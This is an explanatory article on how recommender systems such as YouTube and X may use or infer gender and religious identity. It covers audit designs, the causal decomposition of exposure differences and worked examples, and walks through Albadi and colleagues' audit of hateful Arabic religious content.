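# Whether gender and religious identity change what recommender systems show people

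## What recommenders use and which effect an audit should measure

A recommender system selects and orders content for each user, such as the videos on a YouTube homepage, the posts in a social media feed or the vacancies on a job site. Two people rarely get the same selection, and researchers have asked whether gender and religious identity account for part of the difference. In *Deradicalizing YouTube*, Albadi, Kurdi and Mishra (2022) reported from tests with eight Google accounts that these two characteristics "can substantially affect the extent of exposure to hateful content" in Arabic.

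Exposure here means the content a recommender shows a user, whether or not the user opens it. Titles, thumbnails and users' own interests also affect what people watch, but much of their viewing comes from recommendations. YouTube has attributed more than 70% of its viewing time to them, according to Albadi and colleagues. Outsiders can measure exposure with an audit, a systematic test of a system's inputs and outputs, usually without access to its code. To design one, an auditor needs to know roughly how a recommender builds a feed and which facts about a user could change it.

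### From a large pool to a ranked feed

Platforms hold far too many items to examine closely each time someone opens an app, so recommenders work in stages. A quick search narrows the pool to some candidates, and a slower model then ranks them.

xAI's *X For You Feed Algorithm* (2026), published with the feed's code, gives an unusually detailed description of how the social network X recommends posts. When a user opens the For You feed, the server first fetches the user's recent likes, replies and shares, the list of accounts they follow, their IP address, and a record of posts it has already served them. It then gathers candidates, which are recent posts by accounts the user follows and posts from across X found through a similarity search. For that search, one neural network turns the user's features and history into a list of numbers, another turns every post into a list of the same kind,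 and the search keeps the posts whose numbers best match the user's. Filters remove duplicates, old posts, posts by blocked authors and posts containing muted words.

Ranking comes next. A transformer, the type of neural network that also underlies chatbots, estimates the probability that this user will take each of fifteen actions on a post, among them liking it, replying to it, lingering on it, muting its author and reporting it. The system multiplies each probability by a weight and adds up the results:

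Final score = Σ (weight of action × probability of action)

Likes and shares carry positive weights, while blocks, mutes and reports carry negative ones. The system then lowers the scores of authors who appear repeatedly, adjusts the scores of posts from outside the user's network, and keeps the highest-scoring posts. A final filter removes spam, deleted posts and violent material.

A fact about the user can keep a post out of the candidate pool or push it down the ranking. An auditor sees only the finished feed, so they cannot tell which happened. The transformer scores each post separately from the other candidates, so if it gives the same post different scores for two accounts at the same moment, the difference comes from the context attached to the accounts.

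YouTube publishes much less about how its recommender works. According to its help page for viewers, the system compares a person's viewing habits with other people's similar habits and uses the comparison to suggest videos. This is collaborative filtering, which recommends what people with similar histories watched or liked. YouTube's page for creators describes the pattern as "viewers of video A also watched video B". The system can do this without data on a user's gender or religion, but both can still affect what it recommends if people of one group tend to watch the same things.

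### The information attached to an account

The most obvious way for a recommender to get a user's gender is from a stated attribute, which is a characteristic that appears on the account itself, such as an entry in a gender field or a gendered display name. People sign in to YouTube with a Google account, where the gender field is optional. Google says on its help page that an answer helps it provide "more relevant, tailored content you might be interested in, like ads". This explanation doesn't explicitly mention recommendations, whereas Google says it uses date of birth to determine the user's age group for personalised recommendations and ads.

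YouTube's documentation does not settle whether its recommender uses gender. The primary signals it lists are watch history, search history, subscriptions, likes and dislikes, two kinds of "show me less of this" feedback, and satisfaction surveys. Gender is not among them, but these are only the primary signals out of what the company says are over 80 billion pieces of information. Albadi and colleagues, summarising YouTube's own accounts of its system, include age, gender and location among the personal data behind personalisation. TikTok (2023) also leaves the use of gender open, since it names "device and account settings" among the factors behind its feed. An auditor can use company documents to choose which inputs to test, but not to determine how much any one of them matters.

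A platform that doesn't ask for a user's gender may infer it from their name. X does not ask users to declare a gender, so in *Using AI Agents to Automate Black-Box Audits of Personalization Algorithms at Scale*, Morosini, Cen and colleagues (2026) used display names to signal gender and IP addresses to signal location in an experiment on X. They could not verify that X infers gender from names or location from IP addresses, though they note that advertisers routinely infer demographics from both. In *The Public Code Behind xAI's "For You" Feed*, a software developer's reading of the May 2026 release, Aras identifies a step that can attach a guessed gender and a confidence score to a request for a feed. The public code does not show what later stages do with the guess.

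Such a guess is an inferred attribute, a characteristic that a system can work out from behaviour or other traces. It may be an explicit label, as in X's code, or only implicit in the numbers that represent a user.

Location needs separate care because every connection carries an IP address, which can reveal roughly where the user is. An auditor who runs the "female" account from one city and the "male" account from another has varied both location and gender.

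Recommenders also use watch history, the record of what an account has viewed. YouTube describes it as the main basis for homepage recommendations, and the video now playing as the main signal for what comes next. YouTube also considers what a viewer ignored or dismissed, how much of each video they watched, and the languages of the content. A watch history can contain proxies for an attribute, meaning information correlated with it, such as regular viewing of a particular cleric.

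Recommenders often have only proxies for religion. Google's help page describes profile fields for name, birthday and gender but none for religion, so YouTube has to get any signal of a Sunni or Shia identity from another source. Albadi and colleagues set gender in the profile but established religious identity through viewing. Gender and religion results from the same audit can therefore reflect different kinds of input.

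### Three ways to observe exposure

Researchers who want to know what a platform shows to whom can build their own users, borrow real ones, or rely on the platform.

A test account, often called a sock puppet, is one that researchers create and operate to see what a platform shows it. This lets them control the account's history. In *YouTube, The Great Radicalizer?*, Haroon, Chhabra and colleagues (2022) trained more than 100,000 automated browsers by having each watch 30 seconds of each of 100 randomly chosen videos with one political leaning. They then recorded the homepage and followed the chain of "up next" suggestions. Because the researchers controlled everything the browsers watched in training, no unknown viewing history could explain what YouTube then recommended.

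Test accounts behave artificially. Morosini and colleagues call rule-following accounts "flat" because they react predictably where people do not. The problem is worse for accounts with no behaviour at all. Haroon and colleagues discuss two earlier audits that used accounts without any watch history and found that about 5% and 16% of recommendation paths led from moderate to extreme channels. They argue that these figures are probably too low, since an empty history gives the system nothing to reinforce. In an audit of gender, fresh accounts could instead lead to an overestimate. The gender field may be one of the few facts the system has about a fresh account, so it could affect recommendations more than it would for someone with years of viewing history.

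A gender audit is also harder to run at scale. Haroon and colleagues did not log their browsers in to Google accounts, partly because creating one for each was infeasible, and relied on cookies for personalisation. A gender field exists only on an account, so anyone who wants to test it has to create and maintain real accounts. This helps to explain why Albadi and colleagues had only eight accounts and Morosini and colleagues had only 1,120, even with automated agents.

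The second approach uses data that people donate or allow researchers to collect. Its strength is that the users, their histories and their feeds are all real. *Rabble-Rousers in the New King's Court* (Efstratiou, Duskin and colleagues, 2025) uses such data, which Milli and colleagues collected from 806 Twitter users in the United States in February 2023. The data include two feeds for each participant from the same moment, one ranked by Twitter's algorithm and one in reverse-chronological order.

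Researchers who study real users give up control over who takes part and what those people have done before. In the sample that Efstratiou and colleagues used, 76.7% of participants leaned left. To balance it, they paired each of 188 right-leaning participants with a left-leaning one of similar age, education, income, race, gender and reasons for using Twitter, which left fewer than half of the original group. Matching can balance a sample on the traits that researchers recorded, but it cannot separate a person's choices from the feed that grew out of them. Haroon and colleagues raise this objection to studies of real viewing, which they say cannot "tease apart" the recommendations from the user's actions.

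Unlike the other two approaches, platforms can randomise the system itself across real users. Huszár and colleagues (2022), a team of Twitter staff and outside academics, compared the algorithmic feed with the chronological one across about two million randomly assigned users. Efstratiou and colleagues describe the study as one of the largest of its kind. Random assignment on that scale gives very strong evidence of cause, but Morosini and colleagues observe that such experiments are rare and happen at the platform's discretion. The platform also chooses what to test. The Twitter study varied the type of feed but not users' attributes. A company could also withhold the gender field from its ranking model for a random half of users and compare the feeds, but an outsider cannot run that test.

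### Three effects that one sentence can describe

Suppose an audit concludes that women see more political content than men. The sentence could refer to any of these quantities:

- The effect of the stated attribute is the change in exposure when only the stated attribute changes and the user's way of behaving stays the same.
- The effect of group-typical behaviour is the change in exposure when the account behaves as members of one group commonly do and not as members of another do.
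- The overall group difference is the difference in exposure between real members of two groups, whatever causes it.

The difference between groups and the effect of group membership itself can be very different in size. Efstratiou and colleagues, who studied accounts that write posts rather than readers, found that right-leaning accounts gained more visibility from Twitter's algorithm than left-leaning ones. The gain associated with leaning right disappeared once the researchers accounted for posting style, verification status and attention from Elon Musk, the platform's owner, so political leaning itself did not explain the difference.

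Morosini and colleagues give a formula for the first effect:

Δ = E[Y | signal s₁, behaviour π] − E[Y | signal s₀, behaviour π]

Y is whatever the auditor measures over the whole life of an account, such as the percentage of its feed that is political. The signal s is something the platform can see or confidently infer, and s₁ and s₀ are two of its values, such as a female and a male display name. E is the expected value, estimated in practice by averaging over many accounts because individual feeds vary by chance. The vertical bar means "given". The behaviour policy π is a rule that sets how likely the user is to like, follow or ignore any item they see. Both sides of the subtraction use the same π, so the difference measures only the effect of the signal.

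Two accounts that follow the same rule can still build up different histories. Suppose the rule is to like most posts about elections. If the platform shows the account with the female name slightly more election posts on the first day, that account will like more of them, and its feed on the second day will contain more again. The formula includes both the initial difference and this feedback in Δ, because the name caused both. An auditor who makes both accounts watch an identical list of videos removes the feedback and measures a narrower effect, the influence of the name when the history is held fixed. Both effects are reasonable to measure, but they can differ, so an audit report should state which one it measured.

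Few audits have measured Δ in either form. One obstacle is practical. An outsider cannot rewind an account, change its gender and run it again, so the comparison has to come from separate accounts that researchers assign to one signal or the other, preferably at random. The larger obstacle is that signal and behaviour usually travel together. Real women and men bring their own habits along with their names. Test accounts have the same problem by construction, because a researcher who sets out to create a "female user" tends to fill in the gender field and also write a script of what such a user would watch. Morosini and colleagues express the resulting comparison like this:

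E[Y | s₁, π₁] − E[Y | s₀, π₀]

Here both terms change at once. The authors do not call the comparison invalid; their objection is that it mixes the platform's response to who the user appears to be with its response to what the user does. Adding and subtracting one middle term separates the two:

(E[Y | s₁, π₁] − E[Y | s₀, π₁]) + (E[Y | s₀, π₁] − E[Y | s₀, π₀])

The first bracket is the effect of the stated attribute when behaviour follows π₁. The second is the effect of group-typical behaviour when the account states s₀. The term they share, E[Y | s₀, π₁], describes an account listed as male that behaves as women commonly do. An audit with neither this account nor the reverse, one listed as female that behaves as men commonly do, cannot show which bracket its result came from.

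### A worked example

The following example uses invented numbers. Suppose people use a video platform in only two ways, which produce history A and history B, and the outcome is the share of the feed that is political.

| | Account says female | Account says male | Effect of the stated attribute |
|---|---|---|---|
| History A | 18% | 17% | 1 point |
| History B | 13% | 12% | 1 point |
| Effect of behaviour (A minus B) | 5 points | 5 points | |

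Now let 80% of women and 20% of men have history A, and let everyone state their gender accurately. The average woman's feed is then

0.8 × 18 + 0.2 × 13 = 17% political,

and the average man's is

0.2 × 17 + 0.8 × 12 = 13%.

The overall group difference is 4 percentage points. If every woman changed her gender field to male and kept watching as before, the women's average would fall by 1 point, to 0.8 × 17 + 0.2 × 12 = 16%. The stated attribute therefore accounts for 1 point of the gap. The other 3 points remain even when every account lists male, and they come from behaviour. History A adds 5 points to a feed and is 60 percentage points more common among women, which gives 0.6 × 5 = 3.

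Three competent audits of this platform could report three different figures. An audit that changes only the gender field would measure a gap of 1 point. One that collects feeds from a representative sample of women and men would measure 4. A third might compare a "typical woman" account, set to female with history A, with a "typical man" account, set to male with history B. It would measure 18 − 12 = 6 points, which is more than the gap between real women and men because the two accounts leave out the fifth of women who have history B and the fifth of men who have history A. Test accounts built from each group's most characteristic habits will tend to exaggerate the difference between the groups in this way.

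The split into 1 and 3 also depends on the fact that stating "female" adds one point under either history. Suppose a second platform has the same table, except that an account with history B gets 12% whichever gender it states. Women now average 16.8% and men still 13%, a gap of 3.8 points. If the women switch their fields to male, their average drops by 0.8 points, so the attribute's share of the gap is 0.8. If the men switch theirs to female, their average rises by only 0.2 points, because few of them have the history under which the field matters. Both 0.8 and 0.2 are correct answers for the attribute's share, so an auditor would do better to report the field's effect separately for each history than to publish a single split. The auditor should also test more than one history, because a test with history B alone would find no effect of gender on this second platform.

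### Which effect answers which complaint

People may object to what a recommender shows women and men for quite different reasons, and a measure suited to one objection can be useless for another.

A complaint of different treatment is that two people did the same things and got different feeds because one of them is a woman. The effect of the stated attribute, which was 1 point in the original table, addresses this complaint. To measure it, an auditor needs accounts that behave the same way and differ only in the stated field or name. A result near zero shows only that the field makes little difference for the histories tested. If the system infers gender from viewing, changing the field may not change the inferred value, so the platform could still be using gender.

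The complaint about stereotyped feeds concerns what happens after a few choices. Someone watches some videos that are popular with women, and the feed fills with more of what women are supposed to like, even if the gender field is blank. To test this complaint, an audit should measure the effect of group-typical behaviour, which is the 5-point difference between history A and history B, by varying the histories while holding the stated gender constant. If researchers take the histories from records of what women and men actually watch, the result concerns the platform's response to real habits. If they make the histories up, the result may depend as much on their own assumptions about women and men as on the platform.

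An audit of unequal exposure to harm should measure the overall difference between groups. If the political content in the example were hateful content, women would see it in 17% of their feeds and men in 13%. A regulator or parent worried about harm would care about the whole 4-point gap, including the 3 points that would remain if the platform deleted its gender field. Measuring that gap requires either feeds from a representative sample of real users in both groups or the platform's own records. Test accounts can fill in the four cells of the table, but they can't show how many women have history A.

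## How gender and religion can enter a recommendation

When women and men get different feeds, the platform may be giving its models a stored value for each user's gender, or the models may be responding to viewing habits that differ between women and men. Religion mostly enters through habits, because large platforms seldom ask users about it. Engineers have publicly described some of these routes, researchers have demonstrated others on open data, and a few remain only plausible.

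### Gender as an input to the model

The best-known account of YouTube's recommender, Covington and Adams's *Deep Neural Networks for YouTube Recommendations* (2016), is a decade old. It described two neural networks, one that picked a few hundred candidate videos and one that ranked them. The Morning Paper's summary, *Deep neural networks for YouTube recommendations* (2016), lists the candidate network's inputs as watch history, search history, and demographic and geographic features. According to a later summary, *Deep Neural Networks for Youtube Recommendations (Paper Summary)* (2017), the user's gender and age were entered directly into the network as numbers between 0 and 1. As in X's search for candidates, the network turned its inputs into a list of numbers, known as an embedding, and matched it against the videos, so a different gender value could change which videos became candidates.

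According to a reader's notes on the paper, the engineers included demographic features such as gender to supply priors, or starting assumptions, so that recommendations would "behave reasonably for new users". This is another reason to suspect that tests on new accounts overstate the effect of the gender field.

YouTube has since rebuilt part of the system around Gemini, Google's family of language models, and gender is still among the inputs. In the conference talk *Teaching Gemini to Speak YouTube*, YouTube employee Tandon (2025) listed age, gender and location among the things YouTube knows about its users, along with their last hundred videos, their comments and their subscriptions. Tandon told the audience that YouTube uses "all of that" to make recommendations, which is much more explicit than the company's help pages.

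The Gemini-based model receives a text prompt about the user. The notes *Tandon 2025* reproduce an example from the talk, in which the prompt describes a 24-year-old woman in the United States watching a men's 400-metre race on an Android device. It also lists videos from her history and how much of each she watched. Tandon said the older system would have suggested more men's races, whereas the new model connected the user's demographics with her history and found women's races.

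This example suggests, but doesn't prove, that gender affected the result. The two systems differ in many ways besides their use of gender, and the history began with a Taylor Swift video, which might also hint at the viewer's gender. A proper test would keep the history, replace "female" with "male" in the prompt, and run the same model again.

*PLUM* (He, Heldt and colleagues, 2025) describes a Gemini-based system of this design that already proposes candidates for both long videos and Shorts. In the experiments, the prompt had room for roughly 100 recent watches, followed by "user features" and then features of the current video. The paper does not list the user features, and neither it nor Tandon explains whether the gender value comes from the Google account or from an estimate, or what the model receives when someone leaves the field blank.

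Some YouTube recommendations don't use the gender field. The new model was expensive to run, so engineers also used it to prepare suggestions for popular videos in advance, with personal details removed from the prompt. Two people watching the same popular video can both receive these prepared suggestions, so an audit of suggestions shown beside popular videos may find a smaller effect of the gender field than an audit of the homepage.

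Netflix, by contrast, says that its recommender does not use demographic information such as age or gender. LinkedIn users complained that their posts reached more people when they posted as men. In a statement that appears in Social Media Today's *Does LinkedIn's algorithm promote male profiles over female?*, LinkedIn's Sakshi Jain then denied that the company uses age, race or gender as a signal for the visibility of posts. The complaints were about authors' gender, so it is less clear what the statement implies about the use of readers' gender.

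Elsewhere gender is an ordinary input. Alibaba Cloud, which provides recommendation software to other businesses, uses gender in its documentation as an example of a feature with two possible values. Zhang, Goh and colleagues write that platforms have increasingly adopted algorithms that take users' gender into account. They worked with a leading short-video platform in Asia to randomly assign about 400,000 users to a ranking of comments that either used gender or ignored it. This isolates the effect of giving gender to the algorithm. But the experiment covered the comments under videos, not the choice of videos, and the researchers examined engagement, such as time spent browsing comments. An exposure audit would need to compare which comments each group saw.

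X is harder to classify. PPC Land reported that the documentation for X's January 2026 code release described a system that had dropped "every single hand-engineered feature" of the old one. Yet the May release contains the gender-guessing step that Aras identified. When it runs, this step requests a new guess for a new account that has none saved, and uses any guess X has saved for an older account. Whether X uses the guess in ranking remains unknown, partly because the release omits a shared module that the code needs to build its request to the ranking model.

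*User perceptions of misgendering algorithms*, a survey of 1,523 people by Fosch-Villaronga, Mut-Piña and colleagues, found that X misclassified the gender of women and LGBTQ+ users disproportionately often. So if someone changes a display name to suggest a different gender and the feed stays the same, the platform may ignore gender, or it may never have registered the new one. Inverse reported that Twitter once showed users its guess about their gender in their settings and let them correct it. An auditor with access to such a page could tell which explanation was right.

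Most of these services do not collect users' religion in a comparable way. Facebook had an optional profile field for religious views until Meta removed it in December 2022.

### What a watch history reveals

Any viewing habit that differs between groups can affect a feed built on watch history. In *Gender Bias in YouTube Exposure*, Tan, Zhang and colleagues (2026) used published audience research to set up the test accounts for their field experiment. They chose cars, sport and gaming as typical male viewing, and how-to, style and personal blogs as typical female viewing.

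A habit reveals more about which group a user belongs to when it is much more common in one group than another. Suppose equal numbers of women and men use a platform, and 40% of women but only 20% of men watch baking videos. Women then outnumber men two to one among baking viewers, so a guess of "female" based on this habit alone would be right two times out of three. Five habits of the same strength, if they were independent, would give odds of 2⁵ = 32 to 1, a probability of 97%. Five real habits reveal less than this because they overlap. For example, people who watch baking videos often watch other cooking videos too. But a model can combine the many weak clues in a history of a hundred videos.

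A behavior can be a strong proxy for religion even if most members of the religious group don't share it. Suppose a religious minority makes up 10% of users, and a cleric is watched by 30% of the minority and 0.5% of everyone else. Among 1,000 users, 30 members of the minority and four or five other people watch the cleric, so about 87% of the cleric's viewers belong to the minority, but 70% of the minority never watch. An audit that trains accounts on the cleric's sermons can provide evidence about the members who watch them, but little about the other 70%.

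The recommender doesn't need to infer whether someone is Sunni or Shia for the proxy to affect their feed. It can recommend other videos that the cleric's viewers watched. If those videos include attacks on another sect, people who watch the cleric's sermons will see more of these attacks.

### Collaborative filtering without a gender column

YouTube illustrates collaborative filtering with a tennis fan who has never watched jazz videos but gets them recommended because other tennis fans enjoy jazz. The calculation is the same regardless of why the two interests go together. The reason may be that both are popular with men.

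A hypothetical platform has six kinds of video and two types of existing user, car fans and baking fans. A 1 means the user watched that kind of video.

| | Football | Engines | Crime news | Make-up | Baking | Arts news |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Car fan | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Baking fan | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| New user | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

A simple recommender compares users by cosine similarity, which is 0 when two histories have nothing in common and 1 when they match exactly:

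cos(a, b) = Σ aᵢbᵢ / (√Σaᵢ² × √Σbᵢ²)

The top of the fraction counts the kinds of video that both users watched, and the bottom adjusts for the length of each history. The new user shares one kind with a car fan, who watched three, so their similarity is 1 / (1 × √3) ≈ 0.58. The new user's similarity to a baking fan is 0. To score a video the new user hasn't seen, the recommender adds up the new user's similarity to each person who watched it. Crime news gets 0.58 from each car fan and arts news gets 0, so the new user is more likely to see crime news.

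Suppose that most car fans are men and most baking fans are women. The table has no gender column, so a woman who starts with football gets the same crime news as a man who does, and the effect of the stated attribute is zero. Group-typical behaviour still has an effect, because more men than women start with football and so men see more crime news on average.

People with mixed tastes get poor recommendations at first. Suppose the platform has 90 car fans, 90 baking fans and 10 users who watch football, baking and arts news. Each of these ten is as similar to the newcomer as each car fan is, but there are far fewer of them, so crime news scores 90 × 0.58 ≈ 52 and arts news only about 6. If the newcomer then watches one baking video, their similarity falls to 0.41 with each car fan, and rises to 0.41 with each baking fan and 0.82 with each of the ten. Arts news now scores about 45 and crime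 news about 37. Because a single view can reverse the order, an auditor needs to record exactly what each test account watched and when.

In *Exploring Author Gender in Book Rating and Recommendation*, Ekstrand and Kluver (2019) tested whether readers who favour female authors are recommended more books by women. They took reading data from BookCrossing, Amazon and GoodReads, the largest set containing 189 million interactions, and looked up the authors' genders in library records. They ran common collaborative filtering algorithms on the data and compared the authors in each reader's history with those in their recommendations. Several algorithms reproduced much of the reader's tendency, so people who rated more books by women were recommended more of them.

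The algorithms differed in the overall share of female authors they recommended and in how closely that share followed the share in the reader's own reading. A recommender therefore doesn't necessarily copy its users' habits in proportion, and one platform may weaken a pattern that another keeps largely intact. Ekstrand and Kluver studied the gender of authors, not of readers. Their result supports the claim that a gendered pattern in the content persists in the recommendations, but it doesn't show what women and men would each see, which also depends on how their reading differs.

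YouTube's newer system gives each video a short code based on its content. He et al. train the coding model to assign similar codes to videos that people often watch together. When they removed this co-viewing signal in a simplified experiment, the rate at which the model's top ten predictions led to the right video fell from 14.4% to 12.6%. If women and men tend to watch different combinations of videos, the codes could reflect some of that difference before the system considers any particular user. This is plausible, but He et al. did not test it.

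### What a model contains and what it uses

Recommenders often compress a person's history into an embedding, and it may be possible to recover gender or religion from those numbers even though nobody entered either. Researchers check with a probe, a small separate model that tries to predict the attribute. They collect users whose gender they know, run the users' histories through the unchanged recommender and save the embeddings. They fit the probe on some of these users and test it on the rest. A common choice is logistic regression:

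P(female) = 1 / (1 + e^−(w·u + b))

Here u is the user's embedding, w holds one weight for each number in u, and b is a constant. The product w·u is the sum of each number times its weight. Fitting the probe means finding the w and b that best separate the women from the men.

A probe's accuracy means little without a baseline. If 70% of the users are men, always answering "male" is right 70% of the time, so a probe with 75% accuracy is only slightly better. Researchers can avoid this problem by pairing a random woman with a random man and checking which one the probe rates as more likely to be female. Random guessing gets half of these pairs right, whatever the mix of users.

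In *Private traits and attributes are predictable from digital records of human behavior*, Kosinski, Stillwell and Graepel (2013) compressed the Facebook likes of about 58,000 volunteers into 100 numbers per person and fitted simple regression models to them. Given a woman and a man, the models correctly identified which was which 93% of the time; for a Christian and a Muslim, the figure was 82%. Some collaborative filtering systems compress user histories similarly, so their embeddings very likely contain some trace of gender or religion. However, the study did not test a working recommender, and a Facebook like may reveal more about someone's religion than a typical video does.

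Even a perfect probe would not show that the recommender uses gender. A system might describe each user and each video with two numbers, and score a video by multiplying the matching numbers and adding the products. A woman and a man who are equally keen on football might have the embeddings (0.8, 1) and (0.8, −1). A probe could always predict their gender from the second number. But a football video with the numbers (0.5, 0) scores 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.4 for both of them, because the number that differs is multiplied by zero. For a video with (0.5, 0.1), the woman's score would be 0.5 and the man's 0.3. The probe would be equally accurate in both cases, since it uses only the users' numbers.

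To find out whether the model uses gender, someone has to alter the part of the embedding that encodes it and see whether the ranking changes. A logistic regression probe can miss gender information that the model uses, because it only detects patterns that a weighted sum captures, and a neural network may respond to more complicated ones. Engineers face the same difficulty when they check whether they have removed an attribute from a model.

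Outsiders cannot do any of this on YouTube because they have no access to the embeddings. Tandon mentioned early experiments with representing users as tokens, which could summarise something like a person's last 500 watches. The company could probe such a summary directly.

### How feedback can widen a difference

Recommenders learn from clicks, but people can click only on what they are shown. He and colleagues train their model to predict which videos users clicked, and they keep updating it with new engagement data. A person's clicks therefore change their own next feed and also enter the training data, where they affect what the model recommends to similar people. To limit this feedback loop, YouTube's engineers also trained their 2016 system on views that did not start with a recommendation, such as views of videos embedded in other websites. According to *Deep Neural Networks for Youtube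 Recommendations (Paper Summary)*, this made the system less likely to keep favouring what it already recommended.

Feedback needs some difference to amplify. Tan and colleagues built a simulation to test whether a slight preference for users of the same gender could be enough. Each simulated user has a gender label and 21 shares, which add up to 1 and represent how prominent each of 21 political issues is in what the user receives. The shares start at random, so women and men initially differ only by chance. The simulation then repeats the same three calculations for 150 steps.

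It begins by measuring how similar each pair of users is:

Sᵢⱼ = cos(xᵢ, xⱼ) + β × (1 if i and j have the same gender label, otherwise 0)

The first term compares the issue shares xᵢ and xⱼ, just as the earlier example compared histories. The second adds a bonus, β, for a matching label. Next, a formula called a softmax converts similarity into the probability that user i receives content from user j:

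Pᵢⱼ = e^(Sᵢⱼ/τ) / Σₖ e^(Sᵢₖ/τ)

The sum covers all users k other than i. The temperature, τ, controls how strongly the system favours the most similar users, and a small τ can turn a tiny bonus into a large preference. Suppose, as an invented example, that β is 0.05 and everyone's interests are equally similar. If τ is also 0.05, a user with the same label is e^(0.05/0.05) ≈ 2.7 times as likely to be the source as a user with the other label. If both groups are the same size, about 73% of content would then come from the user's own gender, compared with about 52% if τ is 0.5.

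The last calculation updates the user's own shares:

xᵢ(new) = Norm(xᵢ + α × rᵢ ⊙ xᵢ)

The list rᵢ is the average issue mix of the content that the user receives, weighted by the probabilities above. The symbol ⊙ means multiplying the lists issue by issue, α sets the speed of change, and Norm rescales the shares to add up to 1. Before rescaling, the simulation multiplies each of the user's shares by 1 + αr, where r is that issue's share of the recommendations. With two issues and α = 1, a user who starts at 50% crime and 50% arts and receives 60% crime moves to 0.8 / (0.8 + 0.7) ≈ 53% crime. If the recommendations stayed the same, the user would reach 79% after ten steps, well above the 60% in the recommendations.

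Under these rules, the average issue mixes of women and men became less alike as Tan and colleagues increased β, until further increases made little difference. The groups separated more easily at low temperatures, while higher temperatures kept the recommendations more random and the groups closer together. A small bonus can therefore separate people who began with no systematic difference in their political interests, provided that the system explores little and exposure reinforces itself.

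The result depends heavily on that last condition. More conventional models of this type move each person towards the average of what they receive, so the user in the example would approach 60% crime and never pass it. Tan and colleagues chose a different rule because averaging can easily pull everyone to the same central position. Their choice is reasonable for a demonstration, but nobody knows whether real viewers respond to recommendations this way. The model also treats what the system sends and what the user takes in as a single quantity, with no separate decision to click, so it cannot show how much a person's own choices would speed up or slow down the process.

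The equations also cannot explain which group ends up with which issues. They treat all 21 issues identically and start both groups from the same random distribution. In any run, crime is as likely to become a women's issue as a men's issue, so the expected difference on every issue is zero over many runs. Tan and colleagues compare the simulation's average differences with those they measured on YouTube and report that the model reproduces the pattern. To match the results on particular issues, such as more crime content for male-coded accounts, the model would need something these equations lack, for example a step that lines up each run's issues with the YouTube results.

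Tan and colleagues state that the simulation does not identify YouTube's mechanism. They assumed β in building the model, so the simulation is no evidence that YouTube has such a bonus. If YouTube does have one, it could arise in two ways. YouTube might treat two users as more alike because their accounts list the same gender, or because they both watch gaming videos, which lie outside the 21 political issues and would therefore look like an extra bonus in this model. The simulation would give the same output either way, but changing the gender field would change the feed only in the first case.

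## Testing religion and gender on Arabic YouTube

A simulation can show how a difference in recommendations might arise, but finding out whether YouTube produces one requires recording what it recommends. Albadi and colleagues did this for Arabic videos about religion, using eight Google accounts that two of them operated by hand. Their audit is small enough to follow step by step, and anyone running a similar one will face most of the same choices.

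### Building the accounts

The eight accounts covered every combination of radical or moderate, Sunni or Shia, and male or female. The age on each account was 26, the reported average age of people charged with ISIS-related activities in the United States.

The researchers wanted to test the gender setting itself, so they tried to make the male and female accounts behave alike. Google also lets people leave their gender blank or enter a custom one, but the audit included no such account, so it cannot show whether a male setting raises exposure to some content or a female setting lowers it. The paper also does not report the names on the accounts. Arabic first names usually reveal gender, so the names may have changed along with the gender setting.

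For religious identity, the researchers used videos by Islamic clerics. Many Muslims follow clerics' guidance even on private matters, and some clerics have YouTube channels. The researchers interviewed six Sunni and five Shia believers from their personal network, asking each to name moderate clerics, who promote coexistence, and radical ones, who promote jihad and other extreme ideologies. They kept clerics whom at least two people had put in the same category, then checked the choices against the clerics' videos and books. The final list had ten radical and nine moderate Sunni clerics, but only two radical and five moderate Shia clerics.

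Each account watched these clerics for half an hour a week over nine weeks, or 4.5 hours in total. The male and female accounts with the same denomination and ideology always watched at the same time, so news events or newly uploaded videos could not affect only one of them. They used the same location and WiFi network, and devices with the same specifications. The researchers browsed in private mode to keep out old cookies and randomised the days, times of day and order of the clerics.

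The two accounts in a pair searched for the same cleric but did not watch identical videos. YouTube gave them slightly different search results even before they had any history, so the researchers made it a rule to pick videos that closely matched the search and had many views. In terms of the earlier formula, both accounts followed the same rule, but their histories could still differ.

One author operated all the male accounts and another all the female ones. If one of them tended to pick angrier sermons, the result would look like an effect of gender. They could have balanced this out by swapping accounts halfway through.

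The religious comparisons have a similar problem. The radical Shia accounts spent all nine sessions on two clerics, while the radical Sunni accounts could draw on ten. A difference between their feeds could come from the Shia accounts' narrower history and have little to do with denomination.

### Collecting search results and recommendations

The researchers first ran a search audit. They logged in to each of the eight accounts, searched for the Arabic equivalents of "Shia", "Sunni", "Jews", "Christians" and "atheists", and saved the top ten results for each term, which gave 400 results in total. They randomised the order of accounts and search terms and waited at least 11 minutes between searches, because one search can affect the results of the next.

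The researchers then audited the recommendations. Each account opened the 50 videos from its own search results, and the researchers saved the top ten recommendations for each video, giving 4,000 recommendations across the eight accounts (8 × 50 × 10). A script chose the order and extracted the videos from the saved pages, but the researchers logged in and opened the pages themselves because Google was detecting automated logins.

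The audit tested recommendations that appear with a video about religion. It did not test the homepage, which depends more on the user's history.

The accounts also started from different videos whenever their search results differed. If a search for "atheists" gave one account more hateful videos than another, that account's recommendations would probably be more hateful too. An auditor could isolate the recommender by giving every account the same 50 starting videos.

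### Labelling videos as hateful

The researchers labeled the videos with a classifier, a model that sorts items into categories. To train it, they searched YouTube for Arabic videos using 208 neutral terms for six groups: Muslims, Christians, Jews, atheists, Sunnis and Shias. They randomly chose 500 videos for each group and had three Arabic-speaking annotators judge each video.

The annotators' instructions defined religious hate speech as insulting, offensive or hurtful speech intended to incite hatred, discrimination or violence over religious beliefs or the lack of them. One example was a video promoting the belief that disbelievers will burn in hell, so the category covers more than calls for violence. The annotators marked 29.5% of the videos as hateful, 53% as non-hateful and 17.5% as unrelated. Some unrelated videos were about acute medical conditions, because the Arabic word for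 atheism can also mean "acute".

After removing the unrelated videos, Albadi and colleagues trained a neural network on 70% of the remaining 2,475 and kept 20% for testing. The best version used each video's title, description and statistics, including views, likes, dislikes and whether hateful comments outnumbered others. Of the videos it flagged, 67% were hateful (its precision), and it detected 71% of the hateful videos (its recall). It classified 76% of the videos correctly, while labeling every video "non-hateful" would have been correct about 64% of the time.

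The researchers also tested the classifier on 100 videos that YouTube had recommended without personalisation. It was right about 94 of them, but 92 were harmless, so labelling every video harmless would have been almost as accurate. The classifier flagged ten videos, six of them hateful, and missed two other hateful ones. The paper's false positive rate of 4% comes from this sample. The precision and recall in the first test imply that the classifier flagged roughly 20% of the harmless videos there.

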